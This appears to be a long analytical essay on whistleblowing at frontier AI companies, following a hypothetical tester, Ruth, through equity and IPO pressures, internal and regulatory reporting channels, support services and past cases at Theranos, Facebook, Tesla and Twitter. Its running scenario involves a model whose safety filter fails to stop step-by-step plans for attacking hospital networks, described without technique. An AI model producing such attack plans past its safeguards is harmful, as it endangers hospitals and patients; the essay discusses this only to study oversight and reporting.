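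Senator Chuck Grassley obtained a copy of the letter and wrote to Altman on 1 August, concerned that OpenAI's agreements "may be stifling" disclosures that the law protects (Grassley, 2024). His letter and the press reports date from the first weeks after the complaint became public, too early to show what the SEC did with it, so the charge that the agreements were illegal should be read as an allegation.

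### What an employee can lose

Start-ups usually grant equity that vests over four years, with nothing vesting in the first year. Suppose that Ruth's company granted her equity now worth $4 million and that it vests evenly over 48 months. She has worked there for 30 months, so $2.5 million has vested and $1.5 million has not. If she leaves, what she keeps depends on the exit terms:

| Exit terms | Ruth keeps | Ruth loses | May she criticise the company? |
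|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary terms | $2.5 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
| OpenAI's old terms, and she signs | $2.5 million | $1.5 million | No |
| OpenAI's old terms, and she refuses | Nothing | $4 million | Yes |

Under the old terms, Ruth would have to give up $2.5 million she had already earned to be free to criticise her former employer. OpenAI's policy change removed that cost.

However, fear of losing the $1.5 million that has not vested can keep her quiet while she still works there. She loses that money if the company dismisses her, even without a special clause. If she thinks reporting her concern carries a 20% risk of dismissal, her expected loss is $300,000 (20% of $1.5 million), not counting salary. A new job with its own equity would reduce the loss. Waiting to report would also reduce it, since about $83,000 vests every month, although a new grant would put more money at risk.

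Under the usual one-year wait for equity to vest, a new employee dismissed after eight months would leave with none. If vesting began at once, she would keep eight forty-eighths of the same $4 million grant, or about $667,000. OpenAI has dropped the one-year wait, as Walker describes in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. The company may have done this to attract staff, but the change also means new employees have less to lose by speaking up early.

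The amount of money at stake is not enough to predict what an employee will do. Kokotajlo refused to sign even though he believed refusing would cost him his equity. Someone with children and a mortgage might sign to keep a tenth of that amount.

### What a stock market listing changes

Ruth may own valuable shares and still have little cash, because employees of a private company usually depend on it to arrange a sale. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares held by current and former staff with at least two years' service, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

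Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Its employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first quarterly results, early in 2027. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that most of them must then use a 10b5-1 plan under US securities rules. The plan commits an employee in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale. The SEC requires at least 30 days between making the plan and the first sale, and Anthropic requires 60 for many of its staff. Companies normally impose these plans only on senior managers. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that the seven founders cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days.

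If Ruth's company listed on the same terms and its share price did not move, she could sell $250,000 of her vested shares on the first day and $875,000 after the results. That would give her over $1.1 million before tax, enough to hire a lawyer and live without a salary for years. Her remaining $1.375 million of vested shares would have to wait for a plan. A listing can therefore make it much easier to speak, but mostly after the selling dates, which gives a nervous employee a reason to delay, even one who, like Ruth, has eleven days.

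A public share price also makes the cost of a warning visible to her colleagues. After selling on the first day, Ruth would still have $3.75 million in vested and unvested shares. If her warning brought the price down by 10%, she would lose $375,000 on paper, and her colleagues' shares would lose a tenth of their value too. A fall of that size is quite possible. Gulf News says Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 10% before trading opened on their second day, when investors feared heavy selling by insiders.

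Ruth would also have to be careful about selling shares just before she gave a warning, because the sale could look like insider trading. A plan made before she found the fault would help her show that she had not timed the sale. Mint adds that the plans are meant to let executives discuss sensitive business information more openly with staff. If that works, more employees may be able to notice something wrong.

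OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but Altman has since signalled that it would not go ahead while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Until it lists, its staff cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange.

### Pressures outside the contract

Even if Ruth had signed nothing and owned no shares, she might stay silent because she doubts that her evidence is strong enough. This deterrent has the best support, from Miceli and Near's 1985 survey. Secrecy makes the doubt harder to settle, because showing the transcript to an independent expert on hospital networks would itself be a disclosure and might break her confidentiality agreement.

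She may also expect somebody else to speak. In the earlier example, 20 people each had a 5% chance of reporting a danger. Any one of them could work out that there was a 62% chance that at least one of the other 19 would report it, and leave it to them. If all 20 reason this way, nobody reports the danger. Psychologists have found something similar in staged emergencies, where people are often less likely to help if they think others have noticed too. Those experiments mostly involved strangers and lasted minutes, so they are only indirect evidence about colleagues who have weeks to think and can talk to each other.

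Loyalty is harder to measure. The social pressure in Beri and Baker's cases came from many kinds of organisations, but AI companies may have a special form of it because some people join them to make AI safer. They could reasonably fear that a scandal at their own company would help a more careless competitor. Pledging shares to charity doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to stay silent, either. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* describes a class of Anthropic shares that gives employees votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged half her shares to malaria prevention may feel that anything that hurts the company also hurts the people her donation would protect. These motives are plausible, but there is little evidence that they have kept anyone quiet.

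A foreign employee who loses her job can also lose her right to stay in the country. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after her employment ends to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave. That leaves little time to look for work while also arguing with a former employer about why she left. The rule may therefore discourage whistleblowing at AI companies, though this is an inference.

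Workplace monitoring weakens the protection of anonymity. The company can see who opened Ruth's test results, and if only five people did, an anonymous report leaves it with five suspects. Limits on access therefore make potential whistleblowers easier to identify as well as fewer in number. The Global Investigative Journalism Network bases its point about surveillance on testimony, and a survey would be needed to show how many people surveillance has kept quiet.

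Ruth may also fear that no AI company will hire her again. Only a few companies train frontier models, and their managers tend to know one another. The career damage that Beri and Baker found supports this fear in general, though their cases ended in 2020 and few involved an industry this small or this short of skilled people. Evidence from AI companies is mostly anecdotal. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed that year said the firings had a chilling effect on their former colleagues, while the company said the three had mishandled sensitive information. Speaking out can also damage a person's health, not just their finances.

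### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep many things secret. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can be very expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could get a competitor's weights and research by hiring one employee who had access to them. The Institute for Law & AI warns that this would be unfair and would discourage research, because a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its competitors will soon get for free.

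The legal definition of a trade secret gives companies another reason to write strict confidentiality agreements. Information qualifies only if it has economic value because it is secret and the company makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer an agreement that covers too much to one that covers too little. As a result, some agreements may deter whistleblowers even though nobody intended them to.

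AI companies also worry about theft, and a company that is watching for spies will also notice a whistleblower copying files. Anthropic warned investors in its listing documents that state-sponsored hackers might try to access its models, that someone might take a job there under a false identity, and that outsiders might pressure employees to hand over sensitive data. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* summarises these warnings and quotes Jay Ritter, a finance professor, who notes that companies going public commonly list many risks. The filing is therefore weak evidence of how often such things happen, but the worry is reasonable.

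Finally, some safety research, such as Ruth's transcript, is dangerous to publish. Her company would be right to stop her from posting it online even if launching the model were wrong.

None of these reasons supports the part of OpenAI's old terms that covered public facts, because published facts can't be stolen. Defamation law already protects a company from former employees who spread lies about it, so it doesn't need such terms for that purpose. A mutual non-disparagement clause is easier to defend, since it also stops the company from disparaging a former employee to her next employer, but it could still exclude safety concerns and end after a year or two.

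For real secrets, a narrower rule would restrict who may receive them and leave the employee free to tell those people everything relevant. Since 2016, a US federal statute has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Ruth suspects no violation, so the statute would probably not help her. If the same protection covered reports of serious dangers, she could send the transcript to an official and would not need to send the model's weights. Her company could still forbid her to give the transcript to a competitor or post it online.

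The federal bill that Bullock and Arnold support would protect employees who report to appropriate officials or within the company, and no contract could waive that protection. It would not cover disclosures to the press or watchdog groups. That exclusion makes sense for instructions on attacking a hospital, but less sense for an employment contract, which employees could show to anyone without revealing how the company's models work. OpenAI changed its exit terms within about a week of the first Vox report, but the bill would not have protected the people who gave Vox the documents.

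## Where a warning can go and who helps

Ruth now knows that her manager's filter doesn't work, and she has about ten days left. Most insiders in her position try their own company again before they try anyone else. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a 2021 SEC report which found that three quarters of the people the agency had paid for useful tips had first raised the problem inside their organisation. That figure leaves out people whose tips earned nothing and people who gave up after the internal attempt.

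The table lists the possible recipients in roughly the order in which people try them.

| Recipient | What it can check | What it can compel | How well it protects identity | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or internal channel | Almost anything, including the model itself | Whatever the company's leaders will support | Badly with a manager, better with an anonymous hotline | Treats the matter as already decided |
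| Board | Company records and staff, mostly through the executives | Can overrule or dismiss the chief executive | No guarantee, since directors may ask the executives about the report | Hears mainly the executives' side |
| Regulator | Documents it can demand, if it has experts to read them | Answers, and fines if the company broke a law | Often well, and some accept anonymous reports | No law applies, or too few staff |
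| Legislator | Letters, testimony and documents | A US congressional committee can issue subpoenas, while a single member can mostly only ask | Depends on the office | Acts too late, or loses interest |
| Journalist | Documents, and what other sources will confirm | Nothing | Depends on the journalist's care and the source's own precautions | Cannot confirm the story |
| The public | Very little | Nothing directly | Not at all, unless the post is anonymous | Argues about the person instead of the danger |

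### Inside the company

A manager or safety team can open the model and try Ruth's trick within the hour, which nobody outside can do. This is the best argument for internal channels, and there is some evidence that they work in other industries. AIWI cites a 2020 study of nearly two million internal reports at over 1,000 listed US firms, which found that firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines. Well-run firms may attract more reports, so the study doesn't prove that the reports prevented the fines.

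OpenAI was the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The new policy separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". Someone who reports misconduct should get an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days, and an investigator gathers documents and interviews people. A safety concern gets a looser review, which has no deadline and which OpenAI does not regard as a formal investigation. The Compliance team, which runs the anonymous hotline, consults subject experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, the matter can end there. If not, Compliance may take it to senior leadership, an internal safety group or a committee of the board.

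Suppose Ruth's company had the same policy. Her manager knew about the loophole and decided to launch, so Compliance might well conclude that the right person had made the decision. Her strongest point would be that the filter fails, because nobody who approved the launch knew that. She could report this anonymously and answer questions through the hotline, and OpenAI says it cannot access data that would identify people who use its hotline. Her company might still identify her from the short list of people who had opened the test results.

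AIWI had sent OpenAI thirteen recommendations on the old policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that the new policy at least partly met eight of them, and called it the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived. AIWI still found no way to appeal, no proof that Compliance is independent of the executives, and no sign that the promise of no retaliation gives employees any enforceable rights beyond those they already have by law. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had also questioned independence under the old policy, because reports went through the legal team, whose job is to defend the company.

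Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models. Reports go to the officer in charge of those rules, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. An employee with Ruth's transcript could use the anonymous channel if she thought the launch broke the scaling policy. If she only thought the launch was unwise, she would have to rely on the forum or on policies that Anthropic had not published.

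At the end of January 2026, AIWI wrote that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not yet published their whistleblowing policies. A month earlier, it had also listed the French company Mistral among those that had published nothing or only fragments. Some may have published their policies since.

These counts come from AIWI's "Publish Your Policies" campaign, which began in July 2025 and has more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees and legal scholars. The campaign asks companies to publish their whistleblowing policies in enough detail for outsiders to judge them, which it calls Level 1. Level 2 is evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, the number of retaliation complaints and the share of whistleblowers who later left. No frontier AI company had reached Level 2 when AIWI made its assessments, though Anthropic had promised to monitor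 its system. Publishing such data is fairly ordinary elsewhere. AIWI cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

The campaign says that companies lose nothing by publishing, since a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets. That seems right for Level 1, but Level 2 is harder for a small company, where a figure such as "one report, one departure" might identify somebody. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that one company had responded to the request with a cease-and-desist letter, but he would not name the company.

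Reporting internally may be unsafe even when a company has a good policy. AIWI cites research by whistleblower lawyers which found that people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. But if three quarters of whistleblowers start inside, they would make up about three quarters of the retaliation cases even if every route were equally dangerous. Some of the remaining difference probably exists because a company cannot punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

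### What insiders told AIWI

AIWI has also surveyed employees of frontier AI companies. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host, summarises the results in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. Most respondents did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. About half doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious concern. Over 90% could not name any organisation that supports whistleblowers, and none were confident that regulators would understand their concerns.

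Labenz gives these percentages without the number of respondents, which makes them hard to weigh, because a dozen people are much more likely to answer unanimously than several hundred. Koch says in the same interview that AIWI spoke to about 170 governance researchers and some insiders, but those conversations were background research, not the survey. People who answer a whistleblower group's questions may also be more worried than their colleagues, or more suspicious of their employers. Labenz has donated to AIWI and volunteered for it. AIWI plans to publish a report on a survey it developed with Coventry University and opened to any employee of the frontier companies.

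The written answers AIWI has published help explain why people avoid hotlines. One employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". Another found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedure. According to one former insider, managers automatically learned who had attended training on internal reporting. If so, employees could not use the training to learn how to report something safely without their managers finding out.

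### The board

A company's directors can overrule its chief executive, so an insider who distrusts the management may want to take a warning straight to the directors. But directors usually meet only occasionally, and they learn most of what they know about the company from the managers they supervise. A director who receives a warning has a natural next step, which is to ask the chief executive whether it is right.

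Labenz belonged to OpenAI's red team for GPT-4, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in a model. He thought the project was too small and too weak, and the safety measures ineffective. He asked friends in AI safety for advice, then took his concerns to the board. By his account, OpenAI dismissed him from the project for doing so. This is only one case, but other insiders probably also lack someone experienced to ask, as he did.

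Under OpenAI's current policy, Compliance decides whether a safety concern should reach the board's safety committee. AIWI found no direct route to the committee for an employee who disagrees with Compliance. An employee can still write to a director, but the policy does not describe what happens next.

### Regulators and legislators

A regulator can demand documents that the company would prefer to keep, and can often fine it. In the European Union, the AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, has had a reporting tool for insiders since November 2025. It works as follows:

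1. The insider checks that she may use it. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those eligible. They must have a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose AI models or certain AI systems.
2. She describes the suspected breach in any official EU language and attaches documents.
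3. She sends the report through the tool, without her name if she prefers.
4. She returns to a secure inbox to see how the report is progressing and to answer the office's questions, still without giving her name.

The inbox matters because an official who receives Ruth's transcript in an unsigned letter can't ask her which version of the model she used, and may have to drop the case. In its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the European Commission also promises internal procedures to protect identities. Members of the public can use the parallel *AI Act Complaints Tool*, but they must give their names and contact details.

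The tool accepts reports of breaches of the AI Act, so it does not cover a danger that breaks no rule. Ruth's warning may qualify, because the Act obliges companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and launching in Europe with a filter known to be broken might violate that duty. It is unclear whether the office could establish this within ten days.

In the United States, an insider has to choose among several offices. Under OpenAI's policy, staff may go to any authority without informing the company first. The policy mentions the California Attorney General's hotline as a place to report potentially catastrophic safety issues. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. According to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*, she can already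 act under data security law and will get further powers when the state's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Confidentiality is weaker than anonymity because the office may know the insider's name and must then keep it secret.

Official channels often fail because they have too few staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 people sort them, or about 500 to 830 tips each. A tip about accounting fraud at least reaches people who understand accounting. An office that received Ruth's transcript would need someone who knew both language models and hospital networks, and such people can earn far more at an AI company.

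Legislators can take up a danger that breaks no law, and can change the law afterwards. A committee can also call executives to explain themselves in public. But legislators have many other subjects to cover, and few have technical staff. A US bill to protect AI employees who report dangers was introduced in May 2025 and was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

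### Journalists and the public

Transformer's article is by a reporter who worked on Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance and has dealt with many whistleblowers since. He is struck by how often they come to the press, which he calls a "nuclear option", only as a last resort. Usually, he says, they have raised the matter informally more than once, and almost all have then tried an official channel. His account draws on people who did reach a journalist, so it leaves out anyone whose company solved the problem first.

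A journalist cannot run Ruth's test, but he can check that her documents are real, ask experts what they mean and look for a second source. Checking documents has become harder because AI makes convincing forgeries easier to produce. Sources who want to stay hidden are the hardest to check, because they are less likely to sit down and explain the material. Sandrine Rigaud, an investigative editor quoted in GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, says it helps when a source does this, but that few do.

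In 2022, Mark MacGann, a former Uber executive, took two suitcases of hard drives, phones and papers to a meeting with a Guardian reporter in a Geneva hotel. He doubts anyone could do this now, given how closely employers watch their staff. A Harvard laboratory is developing a form that would deliver a leak straight to a reporter's inbox without keeping a copy on any server. The form would protect the message in transit, but it wouldn't hide who had opened the file at work. Four of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it.

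Telling the public directly removes even the checks a journalist would make. Readers can't test the claim, and most can't judge it. They can still put pressure on a company, and for AI companies the most important readers may be their own employees. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that the companies fear their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", making it harder to keep and hire talented people. This pressure can be quick, but nobody controls where it goes. It also works much better for a broken promise, which anyone can understand, than for a transcript that is too dangerous to publish. The law also gives public disclosures the least protection. EU rules protect them only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

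### Getting advice before reporting

AIWI's anonymous advice service, Third Opinion, is meant for insiders like Ruth, who want an outside expert's view but can't safely show anyone their evidence. She would open it in the Tor browser, which hides where a user is connecting from, and write a question that contains no confidential information. She would not have to name her employer. AIWI would help her choose independent experts, put the question to them without identifying her and pass back their answers. She could then decide whether to take the matter further.

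The question is hard to phrase. Ruth could ask how much a step-by-step plan would help a moderately skilled attacker against a typical hospital, but the answer might depend on the plan. The service should work better for questions of principle, such as whether a company ought to repeat a test after changing a filter, than for questions that depend on details she can't reveal.

AIWI can also put her in touch with lawyers who work for free, and can sometimes help pay for a legal defence. It advises people to see a lawyer before making any high-stakes report, even an internal one. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* collects six named cases and sixteen anonymous reports that show how others fared.

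Psst.org's digital safe is for people who would come forward only if someone else did too. An employee uses her own device, not one from work, to put what she knows into the encrypted safe. She can ask for a lawyer or a journalist at once, or leave the information there and wait. If a colleague at the same organisation deposits a similar concern, Psst can match the two and help them decide what to do together. Information that meant little by itself may make sense when combined with the colleague's. The founders borrowed the idea from a service that matches students who report the same person for sexual assault.

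Jennifer Gibson, a co-founder of Psst, told GIJN that about 100 people had asked for support in the first year and that 55 employees had used a trial version of the safe. Most wanted to talk to a lawyer straight away. Psst had matched at least one employee's concern with a similar one from an anonymous colleague. It accepts disclosures only from the technology industry and government, and only in English.

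I would expect a young service to have so few matches, because each match needs at least two people. Suppose each person who knows of a danger has a 10% chance of using the safe, independently of the others. If 20 people know, there is a 61% chance that at least two of them will use it. If five know, the chance is only 8%. Matching can therefore help a lot with concerns that many employees share, such as a bad exit contract, but very little with a fault that one small team has found. With ten days left, Ruth would do better to ask for the lawyer than to wait for a match.

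### Thirty cases and ten recommendations

Advice helps more if there is a good office to report to. In a study published in March 2026, Beri and Baker try to work out from past cases what such an office for AI should look like. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, a US support group, and the other by Wikipedia. They used Wikipedia only for names. For each case, they spent 1.5 to 3 hours reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields covering the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, how the person reported it and their apparent motives. Where they could, they also compared the whistleblower with colleagues who had known about the wrongdoing and kept quiet.

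At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, at least 33% a grudge and 27% a financial one. People have good reason to describe their own motives as noble, so Beri and Baker tried to allow for this by comparing several accounts. A separate study of drug industry whistleblowers, who could earn large rewards, also found that integrity was the most common motive.

They make ten recommendations:

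1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the penalty.
2. Set penalties high enough to cancel out what a company gains by breaking the law.
3. Forbid employers to retaliate, and ideally check on them without waiting for a complaint.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Protect the office's own computers, so that nobody can steal the whistleblowers' names.
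7. Give the office enough staff and money to process tips well.
8. Advertise it, and make companies train their employees to use it.
9. Build trust, for instance by having officials and industry leaders endorse it.
10. Include advisers who can help people decide whether they have reasonable grounds to report.

The data support some of the ten measures better than others. At least four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats, which is a strong reason for the fourth measure. The case for anonymity is weaker, since so few asked for it. Beri and Baker reply that famous cases involve people whose names are known, and that many whistleblowers were too distressed to plan carefully. Both explanations are plausible, but they are reasons to discount the data. Because everyone in the sample reported successfully, the study can't show that any of the measures would have persuaded someone who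 stayed silent. The tenth measure seems especially well suited to AI, because AIWI's survey suggests that about half of insiders are unsure what counts as serious.

### Paying for tips

The first recommendation copies the SEC, which gives a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the penalty that results from a tip. If Ruth's tip led to a fine of $50 million, she would receive between $5 million and $15 million. The reward has to be smaller than the penalty, because otherwise an employee and her company could agree to break the law, pay the fine, collect the reward and share the difference.

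A reward of this kind has a much lower expected value than its size suggests, because few tips lead to one. The SEC paid 47 people in 2024, about one for every 530 tips it received that year. At those odds, Ruth's expected reward would be between about $9,000 and $28,000, while her expected loss from a 20% risk of dismissal was $300,000. If her evidence were good enough to give her a 5% chance of a reward, her expected reward would be between $250,000 and $750,000, and she might come out ahead financially by reporting. Beri and Baker suggest setting higher percentages for AI than the SEC does, because the whistleblowers may be giving up lucrative careers.

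The larger problem is that a reward set as a percentage of a fine is worth nothing if there is no fine. If launching the model is legal, Ruth gets nothing. Even if it is illegal, the best result would be for somebody to stop the launch before it does any harm, and the penalty may then well be small or zero. She would earn more if she waited for the attack on the hospital. A government could instead pay a fixed sum for any warning that its experts confirmed, but officials would then have to put a price on disasters that had not happened. Beri and Baker also suggest that people whose job is to find wrongdoing, such as auditors, might not need a reward, and a company's lawyers could say the same of a safety tester.

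Critics object that rewards invite weak or invented claims. Beri and Baker answer that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. If an office often punished companies because of false tips, companies would expect a fine whatever they did and would have less reason to obey the law. If the office rejects false tips, companies have as much reason to obey the law as before. This is a good reply for fraud, where investigators can usually check a claim against the accounts. But it depends entirely on telling true tips from false ones, which is harder when the claims are about AI. Ruth and her colleague disagreed about the same transcript, though neither was inventing anything.

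Some critics also worry that financial rewards could lead people who would have reported for moral reasons to see reporting as a transaction. Experiments on this effect have produced conflicting results, but experiments do find fairly consistently that rewards make people more likely to report. Beri and Baker conclude that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks. They are probably right about violations that carry a fine.

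## What earlier disclosures at technology companies achieved

The cases of four former technology company employees are useful to an insider deciding where to take a warning, because regulators, courts or legislatures dealt with what they disclosed: Tyler Shultz of the blood-testing company Theranos, Frances Haugen of Facebook, Lukasz Krupski of Tesla and Peiter Zatko of Twitter. The dates only partly support claims by supporters that Haugen's disclosures led to new laws and Krupski's to a huge recall.

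### Tyler Shultz and Theranos

Theranos said that its machines could run medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Shultz worked there in 2013 and 2014 and saw results from the company's own trials of the machines. John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who later exposed Theranos, describes one trial in which the machines detected 65% of known syphilis-positive samples, and 80% when staff retested them. The company's validation report gave the figure as 95%. Shultz also believed that Theranos was cheating on proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends samples that the laboratory must treat exactly like patients' blood.

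His evidence was mostly emails and his own knowledge of the data. In spring 2014, using a false name, he described the proficiency tests to New York's health department, and an official replied that such a practice would break the rules. He then took his doubts to the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and resigned after getting a contemptuous answer from her deputy. The following year he became one of Carreyrou's sources, and the first article appeared in October 2015.

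The Tech Worker Handbook's *Acknowledgments* credits Shultz with raising the alarm first, but regulators closed the laboratory after his former colleague Erika Cheung sent a complaint in September 2015 to the federal agency that certifies medical laboratories. Inspectors arrived within days. In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that problems in its laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy, and in July it revoked the laboratory's certificate. Theranos voided two years of results from its machines. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, and a judge later sentenced her to more than eleven years in prison. The jury acquitted her of defrauding patients, although Shultz and Cheung had been worried about the danger to patients.

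Theranos would probably have failed even without its two whistleblowers, because it sold tests to the public and any doctor could send a second sample to another laboratory. Their warnings made it fail sooner, perhaps by years, and spared some patients a wrong result.

### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen was a product manager at Facebook from 2019 to May 2021, working first on civic misinformation and then on counter-espionage, and could read the company's research on its own users. In *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she told senators that outsiders could not check Facebook's claims about its products, and compared regulating the company under these conditions to regulating cars by watching them drive past.

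Before leaving Facebook, Frances Haugen photographed internal documents, 20,000 pages of them according to Time. A Harvard technologist quoted by GIJN says she put the pictures on Google Drive, which the technologist thought was risky. Before releasing anything, she found a lawyer at the non-profit Whistleblower Aid. According to AIWI's *Frances Haugen*, she gave the documents to the Wall Street Journal, the SEC and Congress in September and October 2021, and her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC. She identified herself on television on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

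Facebook called the documents stolen and disputed what they meant. At the hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn read out some of the company's own figures, which appear in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023). In one, 66% of teenage girls and 40% of teenage boys on Instagram, which Facebook owns, experienced "negative social comparisons". Facebook's head of safety denied that the research showed Instagram caused harms such as suicidal thoughts. Her objection was reasonable, because a survey of how teenagers feel cannot by itself show what made them feel that way. The documents are therefore better evidence of what Facebook knew than of Instagram's effects on teenagers.

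Facebook also objected that Haugen had been there less than two years and testified about matters she had not worked on. This is a serious objection to her opinions but a weaker one to the documents she disclosed, which came from people who had worked on those matters.

On 27 September, after the first articles and before the hearing, Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children. More than 40 state attorneys general have since sued Meta, as Facebook is now called, or other social media companies, and Hughes (2024) traces hundreds of lawsuits to the documents Haugen gathered. AIWI's account mentions no SEC penalty.

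AIWI goes further in its newsletter, saying Haugen's testimony "directly shaped" the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. However, both proposals were well advanced when she gave evidence to a British parliamentary committee on 25 October 2021 and to the European Parliament on 8 November. The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, while she still worked at Facebook. That draft already required the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, pay for independent audits and open data to approved researchers. The British government had published its draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021, the month she left.

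Both laws would almost certainly have passed without Haugen. She may have strengthened parts of them, and the British committee cited her evidence in its report. The final EU text also bans platforms from profiling children to target them with advertising, which the 2020 draft did not. But members of the European Parliament had been asking for limits on targeted advertising before her disclosures, so it is hard to tell how much she influenced this change. AIWI's longer account of her case makes only the more defensible claim that her disclosures "fed into" the two laws.

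The US Congress had her documents first and held the most famous hearing, but two bills she supported, on children's safety and on access to platform data, had still not become law when AIWI wrote its account. Her evidence apparently helped legislators more when they were already close to finishing a law.

### Lukasz Krupski and Tesla

Krupski prepared cars for customers at a Tesla service centre in Norway. In late 2021 he discovered that he could open almost any file in the company, including Elon Musk's personal data and years of complaints from drivers. He eventually took 100 gigabytes of data. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Tesla recall vindicates whistleblower Lukasz Krupski*, the files included about 2,400 complaints of unexpected acceleration and 1,500 of braking problems, as well as information on more than 1,000 crashes. AIWI's *Lukasz Krupski* gives the number of documents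 as 2,300, which remains unconfirmed.

He had earlier complained inside the company about fire risks at work, and had suffered for it. In November 2021 he went instead to the SEC and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Tesla dismissed him the following month. He then gave the files anonymously to Handelsblatt, a German business newspaper, which spent six months checking them and published its first articles in May 2023.

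Customers told Handelsblatt that they had made the complaints. In August 2023 Tesla notified Maine's attorney general that two former employees had passed personal data on more than 75,000 people to the newspaper, which leaves little doubt that the files were real. The complaints do not prove that the cars were at fault. NHTSA had examined an earlier set of complaints about sudden acceleration in Teslas and concluded in January 2021 that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

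AIWI says that Krupski's reports contributed to the recall of two million Teslas in December 2023. NHTSA opened the investigation behind that recall in August 2021, three months before Krupski wrote to the agency, after Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system had hit emergency vehicles stopped on the road. The agency found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, a different fault from sudden braking or acceleration. NHTSA was also obtaining recalls from Tesla before Handelsblatt published anything, including one in February 2023 that covered 362,758 vehicles with self-driving software (Fortune, 2023).

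The December recall would therefore probably have happened without Krupski. His files may have helped the investigators, but no public record shows that they did. Tesla disputed NHTSA's analysis and agreed to the recall to end the investigation, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Tesla Recalls Nearly All Vehicles Due to Autopilot Failures* (2023). Teslarati, a site that follows the company, notes that owners received only a software update with more prominent warnings and lost no features.

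His report is more likely to have influenced an investigation of unexpected braking that NHTSA opened three months later, in February 2022, though the agency said it was responding to 354 complaints from owners. His clearest victories came in Norway, where courts lifted a ban on sharing the data and ordered Tesla to pay him about £10,000 for retaliation.

### Peiter Zatko and Twitter

Zatko, a hacker better known as Mudge, became Twitter's head of security in late 2020, a few months after intruders had taken over the accounts of Barack Obama and Joe Biden. He saw much more of his company than the other three did. He later alleged that about half of Twitter's 500,000 servers ran out-of-date software and that thousands of employees could reach live systems with little monitoring. He also alleged that the Indian government had made Twitter employ one of its agents.

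Twitter dismissed Zatko in January 2022, citing poor performance. He said he had objected to executives misleading the board about security. In July, with help from Whistleblower Aid, he sent about 200 pages, including supporting documents, to the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. The press published his allegations in August, and he testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 13 September.

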